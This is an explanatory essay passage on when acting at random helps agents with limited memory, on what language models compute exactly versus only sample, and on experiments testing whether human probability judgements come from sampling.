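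Constraints can also make randomness necessary. Suppose a toll road costs 4 euros and saves 20 minutes, and a driver may spend an average of 1 euro a day. Taking the toll road every day breaks the limit, and never taking it leaves the budget unspent, so the best policy takes it on a quarter of the days. A driver who remembers past trips can take it every fourth day, while one without memory can take it each day with probability 1/4. If there is only one trip and the limit applies to its expected cost, even a driver with perfect memory must randomize to use the full budget. Expected utility is still linear in the probability of taking the toll road, but the constraint rules out the deterministic policy of always taking it. Keith Ross showed in 1989 that, in a standard class of such problems, an optimal policy needs to randomize in no more situations than there are constraints.

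### Two states can beat any fixed number

Memory limits also affect how an agent learns from evidence. A coin lands heads either 99% or 90% of the time, and the two biases are equally likely beforehand. The agent watches the flips one at a time but has two memory states, so it can store only its current guess.

Icard considers a deterministic rule that starts by guessing 99% and switches permanently to 90% at the first tails. It is right 68% of the time after 100 flips, but only 57% after 200 and about 50% after 500, because even the 99% coin lands tails eventually. Icard says every deterministic two-state rule is barely better than chance by then. A rule that guesses 90% after each tails and 99% after each heads does slightly better, and is right 54.5% of the time however long it runs.

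The best randomized rule also switches to 90% after tails, but each later heads has about a 3% chance of sending it back to 99%. In the long run, it is right 77% of the time with either coin. The occasional return lets it recover from a misleading tails without counting the heads that follow.

For two equally likely hypotheses, Hellman (1972), in *The Effects of Randomization on Finite-Memory Decision Schemes*, gives the lowest long-run error that randomized rules with m states can approach:

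P = 1 ÷ (γ^((m−1)/2) + 1)

γ measures how strongly a single flip can favour each coin. Heads is 1.1 times as likely with the 99% coin as with the 90% coin, and tails is 10 times as likely with the 90% coin, so γ is 1.1 × 10 = 11. The error is 23% with two memory states, 8% with three and under 3% with four.

Hellman and Cover (1971), in *On Memory Saved by Randomization*, proved that randomized rules can outperform deterministic ones by almost the largest possible margin. For any number of states m and any δ above zero, there is a problem in which every m-state deterministic rule is wrong with probability at least 1/2 − δ, while the best two-state randomized rule is wrong with probability at most δ.

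Suppose that a coin lands tails either once in a million flips or once in a trillion. To tell which, an agent has to judge the length of the runs of heads. A deterministic machine with ten states must repeat a state within ten heads, and it then goes round the same loop until the next tails. Its state is much the same after a million heads as after a trillion, so it can do little better than guess. A randomized machine can use just two states, because random switching lets it judge the length of a run without storing a count. It guesses "once in a million" after a tails, and each heads then has a one-in-a-billion chance of switching its guess to "once in a trillion". The switch takes a billion heads on average, which is far longer than the runs under the first hypothesis and far shorter than those under the second, so the machine is right about 99.9% of the time.

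This result holds for any fixed number of states, but the problem has to become more extreme as that number grows. Hellman (1972) showed that for any fixed problem of this kind, there is a constant b such that the best deterministic rule with B + b bits of memory beats the best randomized rule with B bits, whatever B is. For the 99% and 90% coins, a deterministic agent could divide the flips into blocks of 20 and guess 99% if the last complete block had no tails. It would need fewer than 80 states, which fit into seven bits, and would be right 85% of the time, compared with 77% for the randomized agent with one bit.

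Six extra bits are negligible for a computer or a brain, so the advantage matters mostly when memory is very small or events are very rare. Hellman also mentions the objection that an ordinary computer has no natural source of random bits and would need additional memory to produce them. The observations can sometimes supply the randomness. If they are continuous measurements instead of coin flips, the best rule for a finite memory needs no separate source of randomness, because it can respond only to readings in a range narrow enough to occur as rarely as required.

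### Where to put the randomness

Kalai and Solan's *Randomization and Simplification* describes a town where the weather repeats the pattern rain, rain, shine forever. Each morning the mayor decides whether to take an umbrella, scoring 1 for a correct choice and 0 for a wrong one. The mayor's rule can have only two states, and the mayor takes an umbrella in state A but not in state B. The rule can use each day's weather to choose the next state.

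A deterministic rule can be right on at most two days in three, and always staying in A is one rule that achieves this. If the rule switches from A to B after rain, the mayor gets wet on the second rainy day. If it stays in A after rain, the mayor carries the umbrella in the sun.

The best randomized rule returns to A after sunshine and stays in B after rain. After rain in state A, it switches to B with probability p. The mayor is always right on the first rainy day, right on the second with probability 1 − p, and right on the sunny day with probability 1 − (1 − p)². The average score is

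(2 + p − p²) ÷ 3

which is highest at p = 1/2, where it is 3/4. A quarter of the time the rule produces the sequence A, A, B, which is right on all three days. No deterministic rule with two states can produce this sequence, since it would have to stay in A after one rainy day and leave A after the next.

The weather doesn't depend on what the mayor does, and Kalai and Solan show that in such cases only the moves between memory states need to be random. In each state, the mayor can take whichever action is right more often. But the absent-minded driver has to randomize the action itself, because exiting changes what happens next.

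The advantage is also fragile. With a third state, the mayor could count the rainy days and be right every time. If the pattern is three days of rain and one of sunshine, no randomized two-state rule beats always taking an umbrella. If the rain lasts 197 days and the sunshine 168, the mayor can copy yesterday's weather and be wrong only twice a year. No randomized two-state rule can improve on that. Kalai and Solan leave open when randomness helps in general, and whether it is still worthwhile after accounting for the resources it requires.

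When memory is limited, it also matters which steps an agent randomizes. A machine can randomize its starting state, its actions or its moves between states. James Main and Mickael Randour compared all the combinations in 2022 for machines with any finite number of states. Suppose an agent has to press left or right at random forever. A machine that randomizes its actions needs only one state. A machine that randomizes only its starting state can produce at most one sequence of presses per state, so no finite number of states is enough. Main and Randour showed that randomizing actions can always replace randomizing the starting state, though it may take more states. A machine that already randomizes both its actions and its moves gains nothing by randomizing its starting state too.

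### Fixed memory and growing memory

These results do not conflict with OpenAI's 2026 proof that L = RL = BPL, which means that coin flips can reduce the memory needed by at most a constant factor. That theorem applies to machines whose memory grows with the logarithm of the input's length and that can reread the input as often as they like.

In 1981 Rūsiņš Freivalds studied machines that can reread their input but have a fixed number of states, however long the input is. Suppose that the input is a row of zeros followed by a row of ones, and the machine has to decide whether there are equally many of each. No deterministic machine of this kind can do this for inputs of every length, because it has too few states to store the count. Freivalds showed that a machine with coins can. One version works like this:

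1. Check that the two counts have the same last digit, which takes only a few states. If they do not, answer no. If they do, the counts are either equal or at least ten apart.
2. Go through the zeros, flipping two coins for each. If every coin lands heads, team X gets a point. Do the same with the ones.
3. Go through the whole input twice, flipping one coin for each symbol. Team Y gets a point for each pass in which every coin lands heads.
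4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the teams have ten points between them. Answer no if X has all ten, and yes otherwise.

If the input has a zeros and b ones, X expects 4⁻ᵃ + 4⁻ᵇ points per round and Y expects 2 × 2^(−(a+b)). These are equal when a = b, so in a long input X has only about a 1 in 1,000 chance of winning all ten points. If the counts differ by ten or more, X is at least 512 times as likely as Y to win each point, and the chance of a wrong answer is about 2%.

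The machine uses little memory but takes a long time, averaging about 3 × 10³⁰ rounds for 50 zeros and 50 ones. Cynthia Dwork and Larry Stockmeyer proved in 1990 that no cleverer method avoids this kind of slowness. If a coin-flipping machine with a fixed number of states finishes in polynomial time on average and is reliable on every input, some deterministic machine with a fixed number of states can do the same job. A machine with logarithmic memory doesn't need the coins, because it can count.

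Icard gives the example of a restaurant owner who wants to know how many different people came in during the year, but can't remember them all. At the start of the year, the owner can randomly choose a scrambling function that turns each name into a number between 0 and 1, then use it all year and remember only the smallest number so far. Repeat visits don't affect the result, because the same name always gives the same number. If 5,000 different people came, the smallest number will typically be about 1/5,000, and its inverse is a rough estimate of the total. Noga Alon, Yossi Matias and Mario Szegedy proved in the 1990s that no deterministic method can reliably give even an approximate answer with so little memory.

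But if the restaurant has a visitors' book, the owner can count exactly without randomness. For each entry, the owner looks back to see whether the name has appeared before, and adds one to the count if it has not. This takes two bookmarks and a counter, which is the kind of memory that L allows, but it is much slower because the owner has to look back through the book for every entry.

The constant factor in L = BPL is also large for small machines. A two-state machine has one bit of memory, and ten times that is ten bits, or 1,024 states. Hellman and Cover count individual states and compare average performance on an endless stream, so the theorem doesn't apply to their problems. Those problems are closer to the situation of a person who hears most things once and cannot add memory at will.

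### Icard's reasons for randomizing, and Zollman's doubts

Icard concludes that an agent can have two good reasons to act at random. One, which he grants is banal, is that it may have run out of time to think when the best option it has found is a random one. For example, a penalty kicker who cannot outguess the goalkeeper can choose a side at random and still have an even chance of kicking to the side the goalkeeper leaves open. More thought might reveal something better, and the physicist Edwin Jaynes held that it always would.

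Limited memory is a stronger reason to randomize, because more thought doesn't remove the limit. Even with unlimited time, a designer who must build a two-state machine to judge the 99% and 90% coins will choose the randomized one.

Icard also describes an experiment by Armando Machado (1993) in which pigeons pecked at a left or a right key. The more evenly a bird's pecks covered all possible short sequences, the more food it got. When only single pecks counted, the birds learned to alternate, and when pairs counted, they learned to peck left, left, right, right. For sequences of three, the shortest perfect pattern is eight pecks long (LLLRLRRR). No pigeon learned it, and nearly all pecked in a way that statistical tests couldn't distinguish from coin flips, which works almost as well in the long run. This fits the argument from memory, but the birds may have failed to find the pattern, which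 would be an instance of Icard's other reason.

Zollman (2020), in *On the normative status of mixed strategies*, is more doubtful that it can be rational to prefer a random choice. Someone who strictly prefers a coin flip to the option it lands on will be disappointed by the result and want to flip again. Zollman argues that a player in a game benefits from the opponent's uncertainty, not their own, and can keep the opponent uncertain without flipping a coin. Richard Bellman and David Blackwell showed in 1949 that a poker player can bluff on certain low cards and not on others, so that the deal supplies the randomness.

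Zollman considers the absent-minded driver perhaps the strongest argument for randomizing, because randomizing makes possible an outcome that no deterministic plan can reach. In Zollman's version, a professor should turn off after the second of two identical barns. She gets 0 for turning at the first barn, 3 for turning at the second and 1 for turning at neither. The best plan is to turn at each barn with probability 1/4, which is worth 9/8. On reaching a barn, she works out that turning now is worth 9/7, and Zollman concludes that she will abandon the plan. This objection seems weaker than Zollman suggests, because keeping to the plan from that point on is also worth 9/7. She has no reason to abandon it unless she thinks that her decision now will also settle what she does at the other barn.

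Bellman and Blackwell's point applies to the driver as well. A driver who exits whenever the last digit of the nearest licence plate is 0, 1 or 2 will exit 30% of the time without flipping a coin, and will earn almost the full 4/3. The driver needs something that varies from exit to exit and is unrelated to which exit it is, and a random number generator is only one way to get it. Piccione and Rubinstein rule out external aids to memory, but the licence plates would not help the driver work out which exit this is.

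### The driver's 2/3 is not a credence

A stochastic policy can beat every deterministic one without representing a belief. *Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* (2023) defines a belief in a POMDP as a probability distribution over the hidden states that sums up everything the agent has seen and done. The policy is a separate function that turns beliefs into actions. The stochastic policies in this section are useful to agents that cannot keep their beliefs up to date, since an agent that can has no need to act at random.

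The absent-minded driver continues with probability 2/3, but the driver's credence in being at the first exit should be 0.6. The 2/3 also depends on how much the driver values getting home. On the same road, if getting home were worth 100 instead of 4, the best probability of continuing would fall to about 0.505.

The mayor's rule similarly switches from state A to B with probability 1/2 after rain. State A occurs on every first rainy day and on half of the second ones, so on a rainy day in state A, the probability that the next day will be sunny is only 1/3. In the coin problem, the randomized machine returns to the 99% guess with probability 3%, while someone who could see the machine's state should be 77% confident in the machine's guess. None of these machines stores or samples from the credence that its situation would justify.

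A driver could act by sampling from a credence, as Icard's account of subjective probability suggests people do. At each exit, the driver would imagine being at one of the two, then continue if it was the first and exit if it was the second. The driver has to imagine each exit as often as they are actually there, which depends on how often they continue. These frequencies match only if the driver imagines the first exit about 62% of the time. This driver earns 1.326, very close to the best possible 1.333. A driver who continued 62% of the time out of habit, with no opinion about which exit it was, would earn the same.

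## What a language model computes outright and what it only samples

The absent-minded driver and the two-state machines act at random without computing a credence, whereas a large language model computes explicit probabilities at every step. Its vocabulary is a fixed set of tokens, which are words or parts of words, plus a special token that ends the text. Given the text so far, the model assigns each token a probability of coming next. To write, the software draws a token from this distribution, adds it to the text and runs the model again.

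The chain rule turns these numbers into the probability of a whole text:

p(x₁, …, xₙ) = p(x₁) × p(x₂ | x₁) × … × p(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

Suppose someone asks a language model about tomorrow's weather. The model gives "Rain" a probability of 0.5 as the first token, "is" 0.4 after "Rain", "likely" 0.7 after "Rain is", and the end token 0.9 after "Rain is likely". The answer "Rain is likely" then has probability 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.126. A language model can therefore efficiently compute the probability of an exact string, as well as sample strings.

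The same numbers can also be used to compute the probabilities of some sets of texts. The answer begins with "Rain is" with probability 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2, whatever comes next. Mazor, Morgan and Pass (2026) show in *Language Modeling is Monotone Compression* how to compute the probability that a random text comes before a given one in dictionary order. For each position, they multiply the probability of matching the given text up to that point by the probability of then choosing an earlier token, and they add up the products.

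The probability that a text ends a certain way is much harder to compute. *Semantic Probabilistic Control of Language Models* (2025) gives the example of a text ending in the word "love". Computing that probability exactly requires summing over every text that could come before the word. The number of such texts grows exponentially with length, and the problem is intractable in general. But 738 generated texts are enough to estimate the probability to within 0.05 with 95% confidence.

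*Hidden Biases in Conditioning Autoregressive Models* (2026) explains that finding the most probable complete text can also be hard. Choosing the most probable token at each step can miss it. For example, a model might give the first token "A" probability 0.6 and "B" probability 0.4. If "A" has ten equally likely continuations and "B" has only one, each text starting with "A" has probability 0.06, while the text starting with "B" has probability 0.4. A model that always chooses the most probable token starts with "A", so it never writes the most probable text.

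### The sum over reasoning texts

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, which is called chain of thought. If q is the question, z the reasoning and a the answer, then

p(a | q) = Σ p(z | q) × p(a | z, q)

where the sum runs over every possible reasoning text. Suppose a model uses method A with probability 0.6 and method B with probability 0.4. Method A ends in answer X 90% of the time, and method B 20% of the time. The probability of X is then 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.62.

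Suppose a language model reasons in writing before it answers a question, using method A with probability 0.6 and method B with probability 0.4. Its next-token probabilities give answer X 0.9 after it has written out method A and 0.2 after method B. Both numbers are correct given the reasoning already written, but the probability of X given only the question is 0.62, which the model does not compute in order to answer. In general, computing this probability directly means adding up the contributions of all possible reasoning texts. With 500 tokens of reasoning and a vocabulary of 50,000, there are about 3 × 10²³⁴⁹ such texts, too many to add up one by one. A single run still draws an answer from the model's distribution given only the question, because it samples a reasoning text and then an answer given that text.

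An agent can estimate the 0.62 by running the model many times and counting how often it answers X. It can also average the probabilities, 0.9 or 0.2, that the model computes at the end of each run. In this example, averaging gives the same typical error with half as many runs. If the reasoning always settles the answer completely, averaging takes as many runs as counting.

A sum with a huge number of terms may still have a shortcut. Here, someone who knew about the two methods could group the reasoning texts and add only two terms. But some sums probably have no shortcut. Suppose a model receives a graph, writes "heads" or "tails" at random for each dot, and answers "yes" if every line has heads on at least one end. Each token is easy to compute, but the probability of "yes" is the same #P-hard sum as for the OR-gate sampler.

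The probability of a meaning is also a sum over all the wordings that express it. Suppose a model answers "No" with probability 30% and gives seven differently worded yes answers with probability 10% each. The most probable string means no, although 70% of the answers mean yes. Longer answers have far too many wordings to list, and someone has to decide which of them mean the same thing. If the model has to answer with a single token and no reasoning, neither sum is needed and it computes the probability of its answer outright.

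### Distributions that no next-token model can fit

Next-token models have limits that more data and training cannot remove. Lin, Jaech and colleagues (2021), in *Limitations of Autoregressive Models and Their Alternatives*, consider strings made up of a logical formula followed by true-or-false values that satisfy it. Checking a complete string is easy. But once a next-token model has written the formula, it has to compute which first value can be part of a solution, and this is as hard as solving the formula.

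They proved that a next-token model whose parameters and computation per token grow at most polynomially with text length cannot give positive probability to exactly these strings, unless polynomial-size circuits can solve every NP problem. For distributions of this kind, such a model cannot even approximate all the next-token probabilities to within a constant factor.

A model can avoid this limit by writing hidden text first and then deleting it. It could pick "A true, B false", write the formula "(A or B) and (not B)", which those values satisfy, and delete the values. Lin and colleagues proved that a model with hidden text can produce every formula that has a solution and no others. Deciding whether such a model gives a formula a probability above zero therefore requires deciding whether the formula has a solution. The model can sample efficiently from this distribution, but under the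 same assumption, no algorithm can efficiently compute its probabilities.

The hidden text must come before the visible text. If it comes after, deleting it leaves a distribution that an ordinary next-token model could have produced. The method also depends on the model choosing the formula and its solution together, because reasoning of polynomial length is not known to be enough to solve a formula that a user supplies.

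*Guaranteed Generation from Large Language Models* (2024) gives a related theorem that assumes only P ≠ NP. There is an efficient next-token model and an efficient test such that no efficient next-token model can produce exactly the texts from the first model that pass the test. Rejection sampling can still produce them by drawing texts from the first model and discarding those that fail, though it may take many tries.

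The most recent result, from Mazor and colleagues in October 2026, is more informative about sampling because it starts from a distribution with an efficient sampler. Take a pseudorandom generator g that stretches n bits to 2n. The sampler draws a random seed x and outputs g(x) followed by x. The whole output can be recomputed from x, so n bits are enough to describe it. If one-way functions exist, the code based on any efficient next-token model needs almost n additional bits on average when n is large.

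The model fails because it has to assign a probability to g(x) before it reaches x. If it gave the generator's outputs much more probability than random strings, it could be used to tell the two apart, which a pseudorandom generator prevents. If the sampler wrote x first, a next-token model could compute g(x) from it.

An ordinary evaluator does not have this weakness, because it can check the whole pair, as with the one-way permutation. But if a model writes x as hidden text and shows only g(x), no efficient evaluator can work, because it would have to distinguish the generator's outputs from random bits, which no efficient algorithm can do. Mazor and colleagues also cite a converse from 1989, which says that if one-way functions do not exist, efficiently sampled distributions have approximately accurate next-token models. The size of sampling's advantage for typical outputs therefore depends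 on whether one-way functions exist, which is the basic assumption of cryptography.

### Grammars and finite memory

Some limits on evaluators hold without any unproved assumption because they concern memory. Suppose a sampler picks at random between a fair coin and one that lands heads 90% of the time, then prints the results of its tosses. After each toss, it stops with probability 1%. The sampler only has to store which coin it picked. An evaluator that is given only the tosses should assign heads a probability of 0.70 at first, 0.76 after one heads and 0.81 after two. This probability rises with every further heads, so a machine with a fixed number of states cannot track it.

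Icard (2019), in *Calibrating Generative Models*, ranks samplers by the kind of memory they use, with a probabilistic version of the Chomsky-Schützenberger hierarchy of grammars. A grammar is a set of rules for rewriting symbols, and it becomes a sampler if it chooses between the rules at random. One of Icard's examples has two rules, each with probability 1/2:

S → a

S → aSS

The string a has probability 1/2, and aaa has probability 1/8. The grammar can produce aaaaa in two ways, each with probability 1/32, so its probability is 1/16. A string of 21 a's has 16,796 derivations and a total probability of 0.8%. Here a simple formula gives the number of derivations, so we don't have to add up their probabilities one by one.

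To compare the levels of the hierarchy, Icard uses generating functions. If μ(k) is the probability of a string of k a's, the generating function is

G(z) = Σ μ(k) zᵏ

The two rules above give G = z/2 + zG²/2, so G = (1 − √(1 − z²)) ÷ z. Regular grammars, which need only a fixed number of states, have generating functions that are ratios of two polynomials. The square root means G is not such a ratio, so no finite-state sampler can produce this distribution. Context-free grammars, like the one in the example, can also use a stack, a memory in which only the top item is accessible. Their generating functions are solutions of polynomial equations, so they cannot produce the Poisson distribution, a standard model for the number of random events in a fixed period.

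Unrestricted grammars are at the top and are as powerful as a general-purpose computer with coin flips. They can sample from exactly those distributions, such as Solomonoff's prior, whose probabilities an algorithm can approach from below.

The differences matter less when the number of outcomes is finite. Icard shows that a regular grammar can then produce any distribution with rational probabilities, and that context-free grammars can produce no others. A bounded agent may still need the larger kinds of memory, because a finite-state sampler for many outcomes could require an enormous number of states.

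*On the Representational Capacity of Neural Language Models with Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Nowak, Svete and colleagues, 2024) applies this theory to language models. Recurrent networks read a text one token at a time and update a fixed-length list of numbers. If these numbers have fixed precision, the network can represent only finite-state samplers in which the text so far determines the state, so it cannot represent the two-coin example. If the network can write hidden text, it can represent every finite-state sampler. In the two-coin example, it writes down which coin it picked and reads that back before each toss. Transformers, the networks behind most current language models, can do the same.

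This advantage is only in memory. An ordinary computer can count the heads and tails and quickly compute the probability of the next toss. So can a recurrent network whose precision grows with the length of the text.

Nowak and colleagues also proved that, with unlimited precision and hidden text of any length, both kinds of network can sample from the same distributions as probabilistic Turing machines. In that case, as with Solomonoff's prior, no general algorithm can compute the probability of an answer. They acknowledge that unlimited precision is unrealistic and do not claim that training would produce such networks.

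### Reasoning as computation

Earlier work on chain of thought was mostly about which yes-or-no problems a transformer can decide. Nearly all the known results place transformers without reasoning steps in TC⁰, according to the survey *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026). TC⁰ contains the problems that polynomial-size, constant-depth circuits can solve with the help of majority gates, which output 1 when most of their inputs are 1. Merrill and Sabharwal showed that transformers with polynomially many reasoning steps can solve exactly the problems in P, as described in *Encoder-Decoder Transformers* (2026). *A Tight Hierarchy for Chain of Thought* (2026) shows that even a small increase in the number of steps lets transformers solve new problems.

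Reasoning therefore adds computation as well as randomness. A model that knows how often it uses each method, and how often each leads to X, could write out the calculation and arrive at 0.62. More generally, it can use its reasoning to run any efficient evaluator it knows. But polynomially many steps would not let it compute #P-hard sums unless efficient algorithms for them exist.

### Filling in many tokens at once

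Diffusion language models start with every position blank and fill in several per round. Within a round, they sample each token independently given the text so far. If "New York" and "Los Angeles" are equally likely and the model fills in both words in one round, half the results will be "New Angeles" or "Los York". The model can avoid this by filling in one word before the other.

*Diffusion Language Models are Provably Optimal Parallel Samplers* (Jiang, Haghtalab and Chen, 2025) proves that if a circuit with d layers can sample from a distribution, a diffusion model with hidden text can do so in d rounds. In the corresponding construction for next-token models, the number of steps grows with the circuit's total number of gates. But a round takes more computation than a next-token step, so diffusion models are faster only on hardware that can process enough positions in parallel.

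The main example is the set of strings with an even number of ones. A diffusion model that can revise its tokens needs two rounds to sample from this set. It first writes random bits with a 0 at the end, then replaces them with the xors of neighbouring bits, much as in the 1987 method for parity. If the model can't revise tokens, turn them back into blanks or use hidden text, and each round is a constant-depth circuit without majority gates, no fixed number of rounds is enough. Hidden text would also remove this limit, since the model could keep the random bits there and write the xors next to them.

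Letting a model revise its tokens can make the probability of a text harder to compute. If the model never changes a token and a deterministic rule chooses which positions to fill in each round, an evaluator can reconstruct every earlier stage from the finished text and multiply the probabilities from each round. If the model revises its tokens, the evaluator has to sum over all the drafts that could have led to the finished text.

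### Temperature and truncation

Software often changes a model's probabilities before it draws a token. The most common setting is the temperature T. The software raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to 1:

p_T(x) = p(x)^(1/T) ÷ Σ p(y)^(1/T)

At temperature T = 1, the probabilities don't change. At T = 0.5, the software squares them, so 0.7 and 0.3 become 0.49 and 0.09, then about 0.845 and 0.155 after rescaling. Temperatures above 1 bring the probabilities closer together. At T = 0, the software always takes the most probable token, so each prompt has only one possible output, as *Geometric Signatures of Reasoning* (2026) notes.

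Temperature can change which answer is most common. Suppose a model's first token commits it to method A with probability 0.4, method B with probability 0.3, or method C with probability 0.3. Method A always leads to answer X, and B and C always lead to Y. At temperature 1, the model answers Y 60% of the time. At temperature 0.5, this falls to 53%, and at temperature 0 the model always answers X. Anyone who infers a model's beliefs from its sampled answers therefore has to specify the temperature.

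Tewari describes two other settings that remove unlikely tokens. Top-k sampling keeps only the k most probable tokens, while top-p sampling keeps the smallest set of tokens whose total probability exceeds p. Both then rescale the remaining probabilities to sum to 1. If four tokens have probabilities of 0.5, 0.3, 0.15 and 0.05, top-k sampling with k = 2 keeps the first two, with new probabilities of 0.625 and 0.375. Top-p sampling with p = 0.9 keeps the first three, with new probabilities of about 0.53, 0.32 and 0.16.

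An evaluator can still compute the probability of an exact string after any of these changes by applying the same rule at each token. But truncation has a large effect on long texts. If it removes 5% of the probability at each of 500 tokens, the chance that the original model would avoid all the removed tokens is about 7 in a trillion, so almost everything the original model would write becomes impossible. An answer that requires a removed token has probability zero, so an agent that counts answers will never see it, however many times it runs the model.

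## Experiments on people and brains

Software can print a language model's probability for every token, but psychologists have to infer a person's probabilities from behaviour, including how the person's answers vary. Someone who samples from an internal model should answer the same question differently on different occasions and give the more probable answers more often.

### Distributions in groups and in individuals

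In 2006 Thomas Griffiths and Joshua Tenenbaum asked people questions such as how long a cake will bake in total if it has already been in the oven for 45 minutes. The median answers were close to the best predictions from the real distributions of baking times, film lengths and other quantities. Vul, Goodman and colleagues (2014) point out in *One and Done?* that people also gave each answer roughly in proportion to its probability, instead of clustering around the best prediction.

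Vul and colleagues describe a similar pattern in category learning. The share of people who put an item in category A almost exactly matched the probability that a Bayesian learner would assign after weighing every possible rule. But when more than 100 people each classified seven test items, a typical person's answers looked as if that person had picked one or a few rules and used them throughout.

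Mozer, Pashler and Homaei objected in 2008 that the cake results do not show that any individual knows the distribution of baking times. They reproduced the results with a model in which each person has only two samples, so the full distribution might exist only across the group.

Edward Vul and Harold Pashler tested this in 2008 by asking people to guess obscure facts, such as the share of the world's airports that are in the United States, and then to guess again. The average of a person's two guesses was more accurate than either guess alone, so the second guess added some information. But an immediate second guess helped only about a tenth as much as another person's guess, and one made three weeks later helped about a third as much. Much of the error evidently stays the same from one guess to the next, as it would if people drew repeatedly from a limited stock of memories.

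Sampling could also explain probability matching. When one of two responses is correct 70% of the time, people do best by always choosing it, but many choose it only about 70% of the time. Someone who imagines one outcome and acts on it would match in this way, while someone who imagines three and follows the majority would choose the better response 78% of the time. Zhu, Sanborn and Chater (2020), in *The Bayesian Sampler*, note that people choose it more often when the rewards are larger. But Wolfgang Gaissmaier and Lael Schooler found in 2008 that people who match are also more likely to find a pattern when there is one, so some of them may be searching for patterns.

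### How many samples are worth drawing

Vul and colleagues argue that an agent that makes only one or two draws may be using its time well, even though estimating a probability to within 0.05 takes 738.

Suppose an agent repeatedly chooses between two acts. The better act is right with probability p, which is equally likely to be anything from 0.5 to 1. An agent that knows which act is better is right 75% of the time on average, and an agent that guesses is right 50% of the time. Following a single sample raises this to 67%, and following the majority of three samples raises it to 70%. The first sample therefore provides two-thirds of the improvement over guessing that unlimited sampling could.

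If acting takes five seconds and drawing a sample takes one, an agent can expect these results in an hour:

| Samples per choice | Choices | Correct | Correct minus wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 720 | 360 | 0 |
| 1 | 600 | 400 | 200 |
| 3 | 450 | 315 | 180 |

Vul and colleagues found that one sample is best even when a mistake loses as much as a success gains, as long as acting takes less than about ten times as long as sampling. Letting the agent stop early when its samples agree makes little difference.

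This counters the objection that using so few samples is irrational, but it doesn't show that people sample. The calculation also leaves out rare disasters and the effort of conditioning each sample on evidence.

### The Bayesian sampler

A few samples may be enough to choose an action, but they give poor estimates of probability. Someone who estimated their chance of hitting a coconut from a single imagined throw, and imagined a hit, would put the chance at 100%.

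Zhu and colleagues propose that people correct for this with a prior over the unknown probability. They use the symmetric Beta(β, β) distribution. If β is 1, all probabilities from 0 to 1 are equally likely beforehand, while a smaller β favours values near 0 and 1. After S hits in N samples, the person states the mean of the updated distribution:

judgement = (S + β) ÷ (N + 2β)

Suppose N is 5, β is 1 and the person's internal model gives an event a probability of 0.9. The person gets 4.5 hits on average, so the average judgement is 5.5/7, or 0.79. Five hits, which occur 59% of the time, lead to a judgement of 0.86, the highest this person can give, and four hits lead to 0.71. Psychologists call this pull towards the middle conservatism, and they find it in many studies of probability judgement.

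The correction can make a person's judgements contradict one another even when the samples are consistent. Suppose the one imagined throw hits the coconut and knocks it off its stick. With β = 1, the person gives "hit" a probability of 2/3, "hit and knocked off" 2/3, and "hit but not knocked off" 1/3. The last two should add up to the first, but they add up to 1. The raw frequencies (1, 1 and 0) do add up correctly, but the person corrects each of them separately. Zhu and colleagues think the correction is still worthwhile, since the corrected numbers are closer to the truth on average if the prior is about right.

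The model can also produce the conjunction fallacy, in which people rate "A and B" as more probable than A alone. Zhu and colleagues suggest that people draw fewer samples for combinations, which take more effort to check. If snow has probability 0.1 and snow with wind 0.08, five samples give an average judgement of 0.21 for snow, while two samples give 0.29 for snow with wind.

### Probability theory plus noise

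Costello and Watts (2012), in *Surprisingly Rational*, had already explained these biases without a prior. In their model, a person counts remembered instances of an event but misreads each memory with a small probability d. The average judgement of an event with probability p is then

(1 − 2d)p + d

If d is 1/7, an event with probability 0.9 again gets an average judgement of 0.79. The two models give the same averages for single events whenever d = β ÷ (N + 2β). Costello and Watts first applied their model to memories, then extended it to imagined future events in *Probability Theory Plus Noise* (2018).

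Their main test uses a law of probability:

P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B) − P(A or B) = 0

Misreading adds the same bias, d, to each of the four judgements, so the bias should cancel in the sum P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B) − P(A or B), where two judgements are added and two subtracted. Costello and Watts had 83 people judge the chances of Irish weather, such as "cloudy", "cold", "cloudy and cold" and "cloudy or cold". Across 996 sets of answers, the sum averaged 0.66 on a 100-point scale, even though people committed the conjunction fallacy in 49% of cases.

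This is good evidence that the judgements start from something that roughly follows the laws of probability, because separate rules of thumb would be unlikely to produce errors that cancelled so neatly. But the result doesn't distinguish misreading from a Bayesian correction, because the correction's bias also cancels if people use the same number of samples for all four judgements.

### Which data separate the two models

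The models differ in how people estimate conditional probabilities. To judge the chance of ice given frost, a person in Costello and Watts's model looks through a general sample for frosty days and counts the icy ones, and may make mistakes about both frost and ice. In the Bayesian sampler, the person imagines only frosty days and then makes the usual correction.

Zhu and colleagues asked 59 students 40 questions about English weather, three times each. The questions used closely related descriptions ("icy" and "frosty", "normal" and "typical") so that the models would make different predictions. If the noise model is right, eight combinations of the answers should average zero. Seven did not, and all seven differed in the direction the Bayesian sampler predicts. The Bayesian sampler best fitted the average answers of 40 students, the noise model those of 18, and uncorrected frequencies those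 of one. When the descriptions were less closely related, the Bayesian sampler best fitted 52 of 84 students. On individual answers, it did better if the models could use at most 17 samples, but the noise model did as well or better when they could use more.

The spread of repeated answers provides another test. With N = 5, β = 1 and d = 1/7, the models predict:

| Probability in the internal model | Average judgement in both | Standard deviation, Bayesian sampler | Standard deviation, noise model |
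|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.14 | 0 | 0.16 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.16 | 0.22 |
| 0.9 | 0.79 | 0.10 | 0.18 |

If the probability is 0, a person in the Bayesian sampler never draws a hit and always says 0.14. In the noise model, the person sometimes misreads a memory, so the answer varies. If m is the average judgement, the variance is m(1 − m)/N in the noise model and

[m(1 − m) − d(1 − d)] ÷ N

in the Bayesian sampler. Plotting variance against m(1 − m) therefore gives a straight line with slope 1/N. It passes through zero if people only misread samples, and starts below zero if they correct their counts afterwards.

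In *A unified explanation of variability and bias in human probability judgments*, Sundh, Zhu and colleagues fitted this line to four experiments, including one on future events such as an early British election. The line started below zero in all four, and its slopes implied about 2.7, 6.7, 3.1 and 6.4 samples per judgement. The estimated β was between 0.24 and 0.35, close to the 0.27 that Zhu and colleagues had estimated from how often English speakers use phrases such as "likely" and "doubtful". A simpler theory, in which people compute a fixed answer and add the same amount of noise to every judgement, predicts a roughly flat line.

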